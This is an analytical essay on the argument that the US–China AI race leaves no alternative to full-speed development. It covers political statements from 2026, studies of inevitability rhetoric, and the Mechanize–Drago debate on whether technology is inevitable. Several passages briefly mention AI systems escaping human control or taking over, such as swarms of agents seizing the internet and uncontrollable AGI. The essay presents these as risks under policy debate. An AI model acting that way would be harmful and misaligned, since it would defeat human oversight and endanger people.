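# The claim that there is no alternative to the AI race, and the case that technology can be shaped by choice

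## What the argument says

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many politicians, executives and commentators hold that this competition leaves their own side no choice but to continue at full speed. This is the no-alternative argument, or TINA, after the slogan "there is no alternative". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made the argument on 15 September 2026. "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," he told reporters, because "we will lose our edge to China", with serious results for national security. Reuters, in *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), also reported that he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI and said that the companies can regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should."

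Johnson named a rival and a prize, and he rejected an international body that might restrain both sides. He also left American companies free to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with the word "cannot".

### Where the phrase comes from

Most accounts trace the slogan to Herbert Spencer, a nineteenth-century English philosopher and defender of free markets. Margaret Thatcher made it famous as British prime minister in the 1980s, when she used it to defend her economic reforms. Other policies existed, but she thought none would work.

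Few writers have applied the label to AI. An essay in the online magazine Meer compares Thatcher's slogan with the present-day message that there is "no alternative to A.I." and draws on the critic Mark Fisher's book *Capitalist Realism* to argue that both pass off an ideology as a fact. But the essay is about the pressure on schools, hospitals and businesses to adopt AI or fall behind, not a race between states. A post titled *A vector for deciding who is disposable* quotes an essay that calls AI "Thatcherism in computational form", but the complaint there is about privatisation and lost jobs.

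The usual word in this debate is "inevitability". Many critics use it, though nobody seems to have counted how often. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes of "inevitability rhetoric" in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, and the newsletter The AI Ethics Brief writes of an "inevitability narrative". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, lists "AI is inevitable" among the assumptions that senators and industry witnesses shared.

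An inevitable event happens whatever anyone does, whereas someone who says there is no alternative is defending a choice by claiming that every other option is closed or worse. Thatcher never claimed that her reforms would have happened without her. The AI argument combines the claim that the technology is inevitable with the claim that there is no alternative to the policy, and much of the confusion around it comes from switching between the two.

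### What the race is for

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set a somewhat higher bar for AGI, the level of the most competent people, and suggest that a superintelligence might be as far above us as we are above frogs. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Since then, forecasts have quickly moved earlier. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here.

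Political speech has made the terms confusing. In September 2026 President Donald Trump renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" and urged other countries to do the same, according to *Super Intelligence, anarchy, and the next Cold War* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). Some news outlets have adopted the name, including VOA, which explains in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that "SI" is what people commonly call AI. So when Trump told an audience at a chip factory in December that "whoever wins SI wins" (RealClearPolitics, *Trump Warns*, 2026), he was talking about the whole industry. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mean something much narrower, and a reader who misses the difference will think they agree with the president more than they do.

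Very few firms can work at the frontier, mainly because of the cost. The Jakarta Post puts this year's AI spending by the seven largest US technology companies at more than $700 billion, which is more than any country except the United States spends on its military. *On Inevitability* (2026), a post on a personal blog, counts only two frontier companies, both in the same city, and describes a pool of leading researchers so small that the same people keep moving between the same employers. The count leaves out Google, but a less strict list would still be short. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by Thorbecke. Making one of the best models is harder, and Chinese companies are short of the advanced chips they need to do it. The United States restricts the sale of those chips to China.

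Chinese companies stay close to American ones partly by following their work. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that they are about six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if they could not learn from American models and from methods that American companies had already proved.

The fear of losing the AI race and the fear of running it grow out of nearly the same forecast. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect AI systems to take over most of the work of AI research. From then on, a small lead would keep growing, because the better system would also do better research, until its owner could easily disarm every rival. A lead large enough for its holder to dominate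 all the others is called a decisive strategic advantage. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they expect people to lose control of it, in which case it would hardly matter who had built it. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation. For them the race looks more like an ordinary economic contest, which a country can lose and survive.

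Many experts hedge between these camps, and one person can consistently hold both fears. Rendall and colleagues add a danger that doesn't depend on anyone building a superintelligence. A state may be quick to use force in a crisis if it believes, even wrongly, that a rival is about to overtake it or neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and two conclusions.

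1. Someone will build the technology whatever we decide (the inevitability premise).
2. A dangerous competitor is racing for it and will not stop (the rival premise).
3. That competitor getting there first would be worse than the risks of racing (the stakes premise).
4. No agreement, rule or voluntary limit on the technology can hold (the no-restraint premise).
5. So we must develop it at full speed.
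6. And since we have no alternative, we are not responsible for the outcome (the excuse step).

Speakers rarely state all six premises. Johnson relies on the rival and stakes premises, and his dismissal of a transnational agency hints at the no-restraint premise. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but states the case for it more carefully. The paper lists the assumptions the case needs, accepts the first four for the sake of argument, and attacks the rest.

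Their list helps show which premises the argument depends on. Without the rival premise, they say, there is no urgency, because the United States has no pressing reason to build AGI rapidly if China is not planning to. Without the stakes premise, second place is bearable. They tie this premise closely to decisive strategic advantage, since losing is far less frightening if the winner can't use AI to dominate everyone else. They also give the stakes premise a selfish and a moral reading. A government acting purely in the national interest needs only to believe that losing would be bad for its own country. But to say that it *morally* ought to race, at least if everyone's interests count, one has to believe that its victory would be much better for the world.

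Without the no-restraint premise, the argument gives a reason to race but doesn't show that there is no alternative. If the two sides could make a deal and keep it, a government might still prefer to race, but it could no longer say that it had no other option.

The premise that superintelligence is inevitable adds little to the case for racing. If a particular rival is racing and will not stop, someone will build the technology, and the general claim adds nothing. If there is no such rival, the general claim gives no reason to hurry. A person convinced that superintelligence is coming regardless might just as sensibly fund defences against it. The premise does, however, exclude the option that nobody builds it before the discussion begins.

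The argument also depends on the assumption that anything less than full speed would lose the race. The list leaves this out because people who make the argument seldom state it. Without it, the four premises support only staying ahead, which may take much less than full speed.

The excuse step depends on all of this and on the moral principle that people who had no acceptable alternative are not responsible for what follows. Someone could accept every premise about China and still reject that principle.

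### Cannot, should not, not to blame

The sentence "we can't slow down" covers three different claims. The first is a prediction that AI development cannot be slowed, the second is a recommendation that it should not be slowed, and the third is a moral claim that nobody is to blame for not slowing it. Evidence against one may not count against the others.

Johnson's "cannot" means "should not". His reason was that the consequence would be bad, which is a reason not to do something one is able to do. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also opposes a government slowdown. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* in The Straits Times, he told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" if their unreleased models frightened them. Both men take for granted that a company can slow itself down.

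The Senate hearings come closer to a real prediction. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Senator Richard Blumenthal moved from inevitability to the view that attempts to pause or curb AI were unfeasible. He compared the situation to a gold rush with no rules and hardly anyone to enforce them. Taken alone, that comparison could support a call for law as easily as resignation.

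A person can also reject the claim that AI can't be stopped and still oppose slowing it down. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, told a forum in Hong Kong that AI is an engineering system built by humans, not an uncontrollable natural force. According to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, he still opposed the slowdown that the heads of the two American companies had called for, and wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, agrees that people control AI but draws a different conclusion. She said on a podcast of the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, that AI is not weather and that the people who build it can first choose whether to build it at all.

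Her point refutes the idea that technology simply happens to us. It doesn't settle whether AI can be slowed, because people also make traffic jams, and no driver can end one alone. The prediction depends on a strong form of the no-restraint premise, in which restraint fails everywhere, in one's own country as well as in the rival's. For the recommendation, it is enough that the rival will not hold back.

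The case for racing fits badly with the claim that AI cannot be slowed. The racing view, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set it out, also involves slowing down one's competitors. American limits on chip sales to China have that purpose, and anyone who supports them believes that policy can slow at least some AI development. A defender can reply that holding a rival back from outside is different from getting both sides to keep an agreement. That is a fair reply, but it replaces the claim that AI cannot be slowed with the narrower claim that rivals can't be held to an agreement to slow it.

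Kevin Maloney, the host of Dignum's podcast, thinks the talk of inevitability gives companies "moral coverage" for business decisions. That is a criticism of their motives, and it could be true even if their argument were sound. The argument has a separate logical problem with responsibility. If racing is the right policy, the people who chose it can justify their decision, and people normally take responsibility for decisions they can justify. If they had no control over the outcome, they may have an excuse, but they can hardly take credit for winning.

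### From "eventually" to "now", and from "stop" to "slow down"

The argument often gains strength through small changes of wording, such as from "someone will build this eventually" to "it will be built now, in this form, by these firms". *On Inevitability* explains how this works. Without a date, "inevitable" covers the entire future, and given enough time almost anything will happen, including human extinction. The post accepts that people may well not be the dominant intelligence a million years from now. But that gives no guidance about what to build today, just as being mortal gives a person no reason to die today. The post then imagines an executive who believes that superintelligence is inevitable and close, and concludes that his own company has to build it first. His conclusion adds a date and a builder to the long-run claim, and also a method, because his company will use the methods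 it has.

The post proposes attaching a number of years to the word "inevitable". Calling AGI "5-inevitable" means that it will arrive within five years whatever anyone does. That claim needs evidence about money, chips and staff, and the post argues that the evidence points the other way, because something that depends on so few companies is easy to obstruct. The inference only partly holds, because stopping those companies would delay AGI, but another group might build it later.

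*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same shift in essays by the chief executives of two of those companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It argues that both essays present the decisions of particular firms and investors as the course of history. Altman's image of a path, for instance, implies a destination that existed before anyone set off. The case against Amodei looks weaker, because he describes AI as an opportunity, which people can turn down. He wrote that AI "simply offers an opportunity to get us there more quickly", where "there" is a world closer to basic human moral intuitions.

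The other change of wording is from "we cannot stop" to "we cannot slow down". Two days before he ruled out a moratorium, Johnson told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. He gave the same reason for opposing two very different measures. A long halt might well give China the lead, but a safety rule that delays American companies by a few weeks would not if they are six months ahead.

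If the leader is six months ahead and the rival's pace never changes, the leader can work at half speed for six months and still be three months ahead. A full year at half speed would use up the whole lead. Amodei has argued along these lines that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead allows, but that beyond that "unpaced" Chinese projects would pull ahead. This limit may be too strict, since the rival's pace depends partly on the leader's. ChinaTalk reasons that if American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the American lead might hardly change.

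A limited version of the argument can turn into the unlimited one if nobody says how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how big it had to be. None of them had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies they favoured that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better". By that standard, the time to slow down never comes, however far behind China falls.

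## Who makes the argument and how it is used in politics

The people in Washington who want the largest possible lead in AI want it over China. Others reason the same way about a rival company, and some would want speed even without a rival, because they think faster progress is good in itself. What might change their minds depends on which version of the argument they hold.

### Four versions of the argument

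In the state version of the argument, the country has to stay ahead of a hostile power. Trump and Johnson hold this view, and governments elsewhere write in similar terms. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises an earlier comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, and called for leadership and public action in response.

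In the company version, the rival is not China but a less careful firm that would take the lead if the company held back. Executives often leave this argument unstated. *The Compulsory Imaginary* finds it implied in the essays that Altman and Amodei published in 2024. Each essay makes its author's firm look indispensable to a good outcome, though neither mentions a competitor. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Altman has since named two main dangers: losing control of AI and letting too much power collect in one person or company. The second supports the company version, because anyone who fears it has a reason to keep more than one company at the frontier.

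A law could address the company version of the argument, because if the same rule binds every American developer, none of them has to fear that a careless American competitor will pull ahead. But the rule would not bind Chinese developers. This helps explain why executives who compete fiercely could ask for a joint slowdown in September 2026 while Johnson, whose rival is China, refused one.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, makes the accelerationist version of the argument, that nobody can or should stop progress. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he wrote that everything good is "downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. He named the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from an innovation until they know it is safe, as an enemy. He objects to slowing down because people would miss out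 on progress, and he would object even if no other country, including China, were working on AI.

Critics have their own version of the argument, that we are trapped in a race nobody wants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, describes an arms race whose incentives push developers towards a point of no return. It proposes an international "off switch" for AI development as the way out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, puts more of the blame on the companies. When he left the industry in September 2026, he accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*.

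"Nobody wants" is an exaggeration, since Andreessen wants the race and Trump wants to win it. But the critics accept much of what the racers say about incentives, including that each competitor has strong reasons to continue while the others do. They reject the premise that restraint is impossible, and argue that competitors could stop racing if an agreement can hold.

### The quarrel of September 2026

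Amodei started the quarrel on 12 September with an essay that asked AI companies to pace their work. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. The Straits Times reported that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled agreement.

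Trump answered within two days, calling the people who wanted a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins", a line he was still using in December. On 14 September he phoned in to a conference where Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, was speaking, and called the companies' fears "a hoax". He also wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

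Johnson said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, the country would lose the race to China, and that this was "a threat to every single American". But Axadle also reports that he proposed bringing AI executives before Congress to discuss how to regulate the industry. In that case he was objecting to haste, a much weaker position than his rejection of any moratorium.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a different position, saying that AI companies should be accountable for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead of China. His remark reached the Chinese press through Reuters, and Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, presented it alongside Johnson's. Bessent's two views are compatible, because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes can still choose how fast it develops AI. A person can therefore accept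 the state version of the argument and favour at least some regulation.

Amodei, who would slow down only as far as the American lead allows, also accepts much of the state version of the argument. Kumari reports that he regards falling behind as a serious national security risk. He also wants tighter limits on selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, which he expects to widen the lead over the next three to five years. He and Trump therefore agree about the rival and about much of what is at stake, but Trump wants to keep the lead, while Amodei would give up some of it for safety.

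Experts quoted in Qi's article in Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, saw both the proposed slowdown and the refusal to slow down as ways of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, blamed Americans' habit of assuming that other countries will treat them as they would treat others.

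Some of Amodei's own proposals support this reading. Besides the chip controls, he asked for a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the output of a stronger one, and he accuses Chinese companies of doing this. But containment doesn't explain why he also wants outside evaluators inside American companies, which would restrain only those companies. Global Times quotes no one who disagrees with its experts, and the Chinese government has an obvious interest in calling export controls on China protectionist.

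The Chinese Foreign Ministry avoided talk of winning the AI race. On 14 September its spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the slowdown debate by saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper good governance of AI. In June his colleague Mao Ning had said that AI should not become an arena of confrontation, as reported in Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Neither offered to slow Chinese AI development. These statements are weak evidence of what China would do if the United States held back, because a country that is behind loses nothing by criticising the race.

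### How the argument works against regulation

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which is used to argue against rules. People who hold this belief think every month gained is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring.

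Nearly every rule takes some time to follow, so anyone who accepts that time always outweighs safety can reject a rule without reading it. The supporter of a rule then has to prove that it will cause no delay, while the opponent only has to suggest that it might. Opponents can also reject a national rule because China doesn't have to follow it, and an international rule because China can't be trusted to.

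American politicians have tried to turn this reasoning into law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The ban did not become law. In February, Vice President J.D. Vance had told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In March, OpenAI advised the government on its AI plans and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google's submission described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no one can control the technology's course.

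Abiri asks whether deregulation delivers the security its supporters promise, and finds that this depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by skipping safeguards will last, that safeguards slow companies down a lot, and that racing without them makes a country safer on balance. He doesn't dispute that AI matters to national security, and he leaves aside whether "arms race" is the right description.

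Abiri argues against the hope of a lasting lead by citing Stanford index figures that show the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrinking from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Qi reports that the index's 2026 edition put the gap at 2.7 percent, so it has stayed small. On the cost of safeguards, Abiri says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he compares AI with the car industry, which survived environmental standards. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

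His security argument covers three periods, which he takes from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. In the near term he expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, which he says only regulation can limit. In the next period, models could guide a modestly funded group through making a biological weapon. In the long term he fears that competitors racing to be first will deploy AGI they cannot control. In every period, a country that rushes endangers both itself and others, which is why his title echoes "mutually assured destruction".

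The point that leads don't last works best against people who see AI as an economic contest. Believers in decisive strategic advantage think a lead of a few months at the right moment would be enough, and a small average gap on tests is weak evidence either way. Rapid diffusion is also a problem for Abiri's own remedy. If capabilities spread within months, American rules alone cannot keep dangerous ones from reaching others, though they can stop American companies from being the source.

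The comparison with cars is loose, because requiring months of testing before release takes time, which is what the racers care about. But many safeguards cause little delay. Abiri's examples include having the companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders, which need not delay any AI model. Competition with China therefore doesn't give politicians a reason to oppose that kind of rule.

### What senators heard

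The claim that AI is inevitable supports the objection that regulation is useless, while the claim that there is a race supports the objection that it is harmful. US senators heard both arguments in six sessions of hearings by a Judiciary subcommittee. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, by Rachel Leach, examines about fifteen hours of recordings from these sessions. Leach listed the witnesses by the interests they represented, picked out passages mostly about three lines long, and grouped them by theme to see what the speakers took for granted.

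Participants repeatedly assumed that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it are promoting American values. She calls the last assumption "AI nationalism". By her account, most of the participants came from the technology industry, though she gives ten of sixteen in one place and counts twenty-one witnesses in another.

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the genie was already out of the bottle, because the algorithms are public and software can cross the world at the press of a button. Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing, and Dally spoke at the third, which counts against Leach's account of it as an industry idea that senators took up. Altman offered a choice between releasing AI gradually, so that people could adjust, and building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all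 at once. Leach points out that he left out the option of not building it.

Speakers at the hearings described China both as a rival that would benefit from American rules and as a country with too many rules of its own. Politicians who say that regulation would give China the lead seldom mention that China also regulates AI. Dally wanted senators to weigh the dangers of AI against the need to preserve the American lead. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, agreed that "something needs to be done" but warned against copying China's regulations.

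Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony that AI was unstoppable but also so fragile that heavy regulation might stall it. A defender could reply that AI may be unstoppable worldwide while the American share of it is easy to lose, which is what the state version claims. This reply holds when a rule would weaken American companies against Chinese ones, but it doesn't help a witness who claims both that no law can affect AI and that a particular law would cripple it.

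Her study shows that the premise was common at the hearings, but not how common, because she gives representative quotations and no counts. It also cannot show that the premise is why Congress failed to act. Richard Blumenthal's remark that a pause was not going to happen may simply have been a good forecast. The senators also heard from people who rejected the premise. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who testified, had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

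### The language of inevitability

Emilio Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* compares essays by two AI executives, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, at about a thousand words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times longer. Barkett finds that both men use the language of historical destiny and admit risks without changing their arguments. Altman briefly concedes the dangers and returns to the benefits. Amodei says that he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts that AI will double the human lifespan. Barkett analyzes only the text of the essays, and he says that his method cannot show whether readers believe them.

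In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied a larger sample of fourteen texts that seven AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. He labelled individual sentences and scored each text for excessive trust in technology. Ten of the fourteen combined the promise of a near-utopia with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. In thirteen, the author admitted a risk and then justified it or explained how to manage it. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, in which he admitted no risks.

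These scores measure something broader than the inevitability premise, since a person may think technology drives progress and still believe governments can stop a particular technology. Pérez-Urbina also found that five of the seven authors became more enthusiastic over time, but he had only two texts from each, and he warns that the occasion and audience may explain the difference.

The two studies disagree about Amodei. Barkett reads *Machines of Loving Grace* as a story of inevitability, whereas Pérez-Urbina puts it among the texts that challenge the idea of technology as an unstoppable driver of progress and propose remedies other than more technology. The passage that Barkett relies on most is hedged, and what it calls nearly inevitable is democracy, not AI. Amodei wrote that humanity was heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical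 tendency".

By January 2026 Amodei was writing without qualification that humanity was entering a rite of passage that was "both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay previewed by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Eight months later he asked the industry to slow down. The two views are consistent if he thinks powerful AI will certainly arrive but people can still affect when.

Critics of the AI industry have also been accused of determinism. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared Andreessen's manifesto with MIRI's *The Problem* and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on harms that AI already does to marginalised communities. They conclude that all three camps treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes. Andreessen, they say, rejects technological determinism in theory but treats free markets and new technology as the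 only route to prosperity. MIRI presents disaster as close to certain unless the world halts the development of superintelligence. DAIR denies that AI is inevitable and says that refusing to build something can be the right choice, but it expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities force a change of course.

Calling MIRI's warning "determinism" stretches the word. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist, and MIRI's warning has the same form. MIRI campaigns for an off switch, which would make no sense if nobody could use it. Oldenburg and Papyshev also chose just one text for each camp. They are right, however, that such a warning can narrow the choices. If the only options are a worldwide halt or extinction, there is no alternative to the halt, and slower or partial measures drop out of the discussion, much as they do in Johnson's version.

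### Who gains from talk of a race

Many critics think the race story survives because it benefits the people who promote it. Abiri says that it suits companies that want to escape oversight and politicians who want a simple story, and that the public is primed to see competition everywhere. He cites *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 manuscript by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the rhetoric of the AI race, and work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and a co-author on why leaders tend to favour aggressive policies. A company that persuades officials that a rule would help China avoids the cost of complying with it.

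Commentators have aimed the same suspicion at warnings about AI. In his January essay, Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", and Quartz observed that such an essay from the head of a leading AI company also reads as a positioning statement. In September David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies by holding back newer ones. He added that the companies had a selfish reason to slow down, because they would face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to The Straits Times. Trump and Sacks were on the same side, but their suspicions conflict, because rules that bankrupted the leading companies would not protect them from competitors.

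Huang sells the chips used in the AI race and has dismissed the dangers of AI as overblown. His income is a reason to check what he says, but he could still be right. Every side in September had something to gain from its position, so comparing motives cannot show which side was correct.

Motives matter more when outsiders can't check a claim. AI companies know things about their unreleased models that nobody else does, and governments hold secret intelligence about China. When either says the lead is too small to permit a safety rule, the public has to take much of that on trust, so it is reasonable to want confirmation from someone with nothing to gain.

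## Will a technology be built whatever anyone decides?

The inevitability premise holds that someone will build the technology whatever we decide. Outsiders can test it without seeing unreleased models or secret intelligence, because the evidence for it comes from the public history of invention. How hard the premise is to support depends on who "we" are. If one inventor, company or country drops an idea, another will often take it up, and most of the historical evidence bears on this claim. It is much harder to show that a technology would arrive even if everyone able to build it decided against it.

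### The case that the future is already written

The boldest recent defence of the premise comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, so people will end up with much the same inventions, "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever they choose now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers only delay the water's arrival at the bottom.

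They call the order of inventions a "tech tree" because each one grows out of earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope until somebody had learned to grind lenses. In their view, people discover this tree and cannot choose its shape.

The essay's main evidence is that inventors often made the same thing independently around the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium with an electric current. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The essay quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought this was normal in science and that a discovery made only once needed explaining.

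Isolated civilisations also came to resemble each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the New World in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, money, the concept of zero, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and his co-founders conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but have a similar camera-like structure.

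They give only one example from AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

The essay then gives examples of failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but failed to stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. Barnett and colleagues then state a narrower thesis, that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to those who adopt it. This lets them set aside nuclear power, which has substitutes, and human cloning, which would take decades to bring benefits. They also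 concede that people may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a technology doesn't depend on any one inventor. If Hall had given up chemistry, Héroult would have supplied the world with cheap aluminium at about the same date. Both men lived in industrial economies with the same science, the same electric generators and plenty of buyers for a light metal, and their success shows that the process was within reach of anyone in that setting. But neither country decided against aluminium, so the case can't show what would have happened if both had.

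The comparison between Spain and the Aztecs avoids this problem because the two societies had no contact. But Spain had not developed its inventions alone. Zero, for instance, came to Europe from India by way of the Arab world. The comparison is therefore between the Americas and all of Eurasia and North Africa, which is a very small sample. Broad headings such as "money" and "bureaucracy" also make the two sides look more alike than they were.

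Most of the failed controls were meant to stop existing inventions from spreading. British law couldn't keep machines secret once British workshops were full of them, but that is weak evidence that a government couldn't have stopped people from building them. Encryption, which looks like the closest case to AI, spread because anyone with a computer could copy and run the software, whereas very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model.

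### Which of Drago's objections land

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago answers the essay claim by claim. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI for individual users, so he would gain if engineers rejected Mechanize's view of the future. Mechanize also has a stake in persuading them, and its essay ends with a job advertisement.

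Mechanize lists the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. Drago points out that people in Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, and carried loads along them on foot. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto their backs. The llama example is weaker evidence, since many Inca roads were steep and had steps, which suited pack animals better than carts.

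The wheel is still evidence against Mechanize's claim that technologies appear almost by themselves once the conditions are in place. People had the idea, the roads and heavy things to move, yet wheeled transport did not appear. A defender can reply that draught animals were also a necessary condition, but if defenders add a condition to explain each counterexample, the claim no longer predicts anything.

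Drago also lists technologies that people lost or never had. Greek craftsmen built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. For nearly two thousand years, builders did not know how to make Roman concrete. Many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state, because they found other ways to organise themselves.

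These cases refute the claim that a technology is invented soon after it becomes possible, since the Greek device had no equal for some fifteen centuries. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that it will be invented in the very long run. Clockwork did return, and Drago says that today's technology is far superior to the Romans'. States now cover nearly all inhabited land, but they reached most of it through conquest and imitation, so their spread doesn't show that each society would have invented a state if its neighbours had left it alone.

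Each side picks the biological examples that suit it. Mechanize points to the octopus's eye, and Drago points to the spider's eight eyes and the many animals that thrive without flying. Evan Zimmerman (2026), writing in Palladium Magazine, cites a related objection from the biologist Jerry Coyne, who argued that real evolution depends heavily on chance. Coyne was responding to an earlier book that treated technology as an evolving organism. Physics leaves few good ways to focus light but many good ways for an animal to survive. The analogy doesn't show which of these cases AI resembles, so anyone who uses it has to argue that separately.

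Drago's most serious charge is that nobody could prove the Mechanize thesis wrong. A believer can say that a society without a technology hasn't waited long enough, or that a possible technology nobody developed must not have offered a large enough advantage. The charge is right about the essay as written, which gives no way to measure advantage except by looking at what people went on to build. But defenders of the narrower thesis could make it testable by naming a technology, saying how large and how quick its advantage is, and giving a date by which someone will have built it. If capable countries then knew about the advantage for a long time and still didn't build the technology, that would count against the thesis.

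He also challenges the example of GPT-4 by listing decisions that made today's AI arrive sooner. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind current language models, although secrecy might have been more profitable. Donors gave money to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff, according to Drago, doubted that it would succeed. His conclusion that such choices brought general intelligence decades closer goes beyond his evidence, because falling computing costs would have tempted others to try. But the two-year gap between the chips and GPT-4 is just as hard to interpret, because it comes from one company's success, picked in hindsight, and doesn't show how long the gap would have been without those choices.

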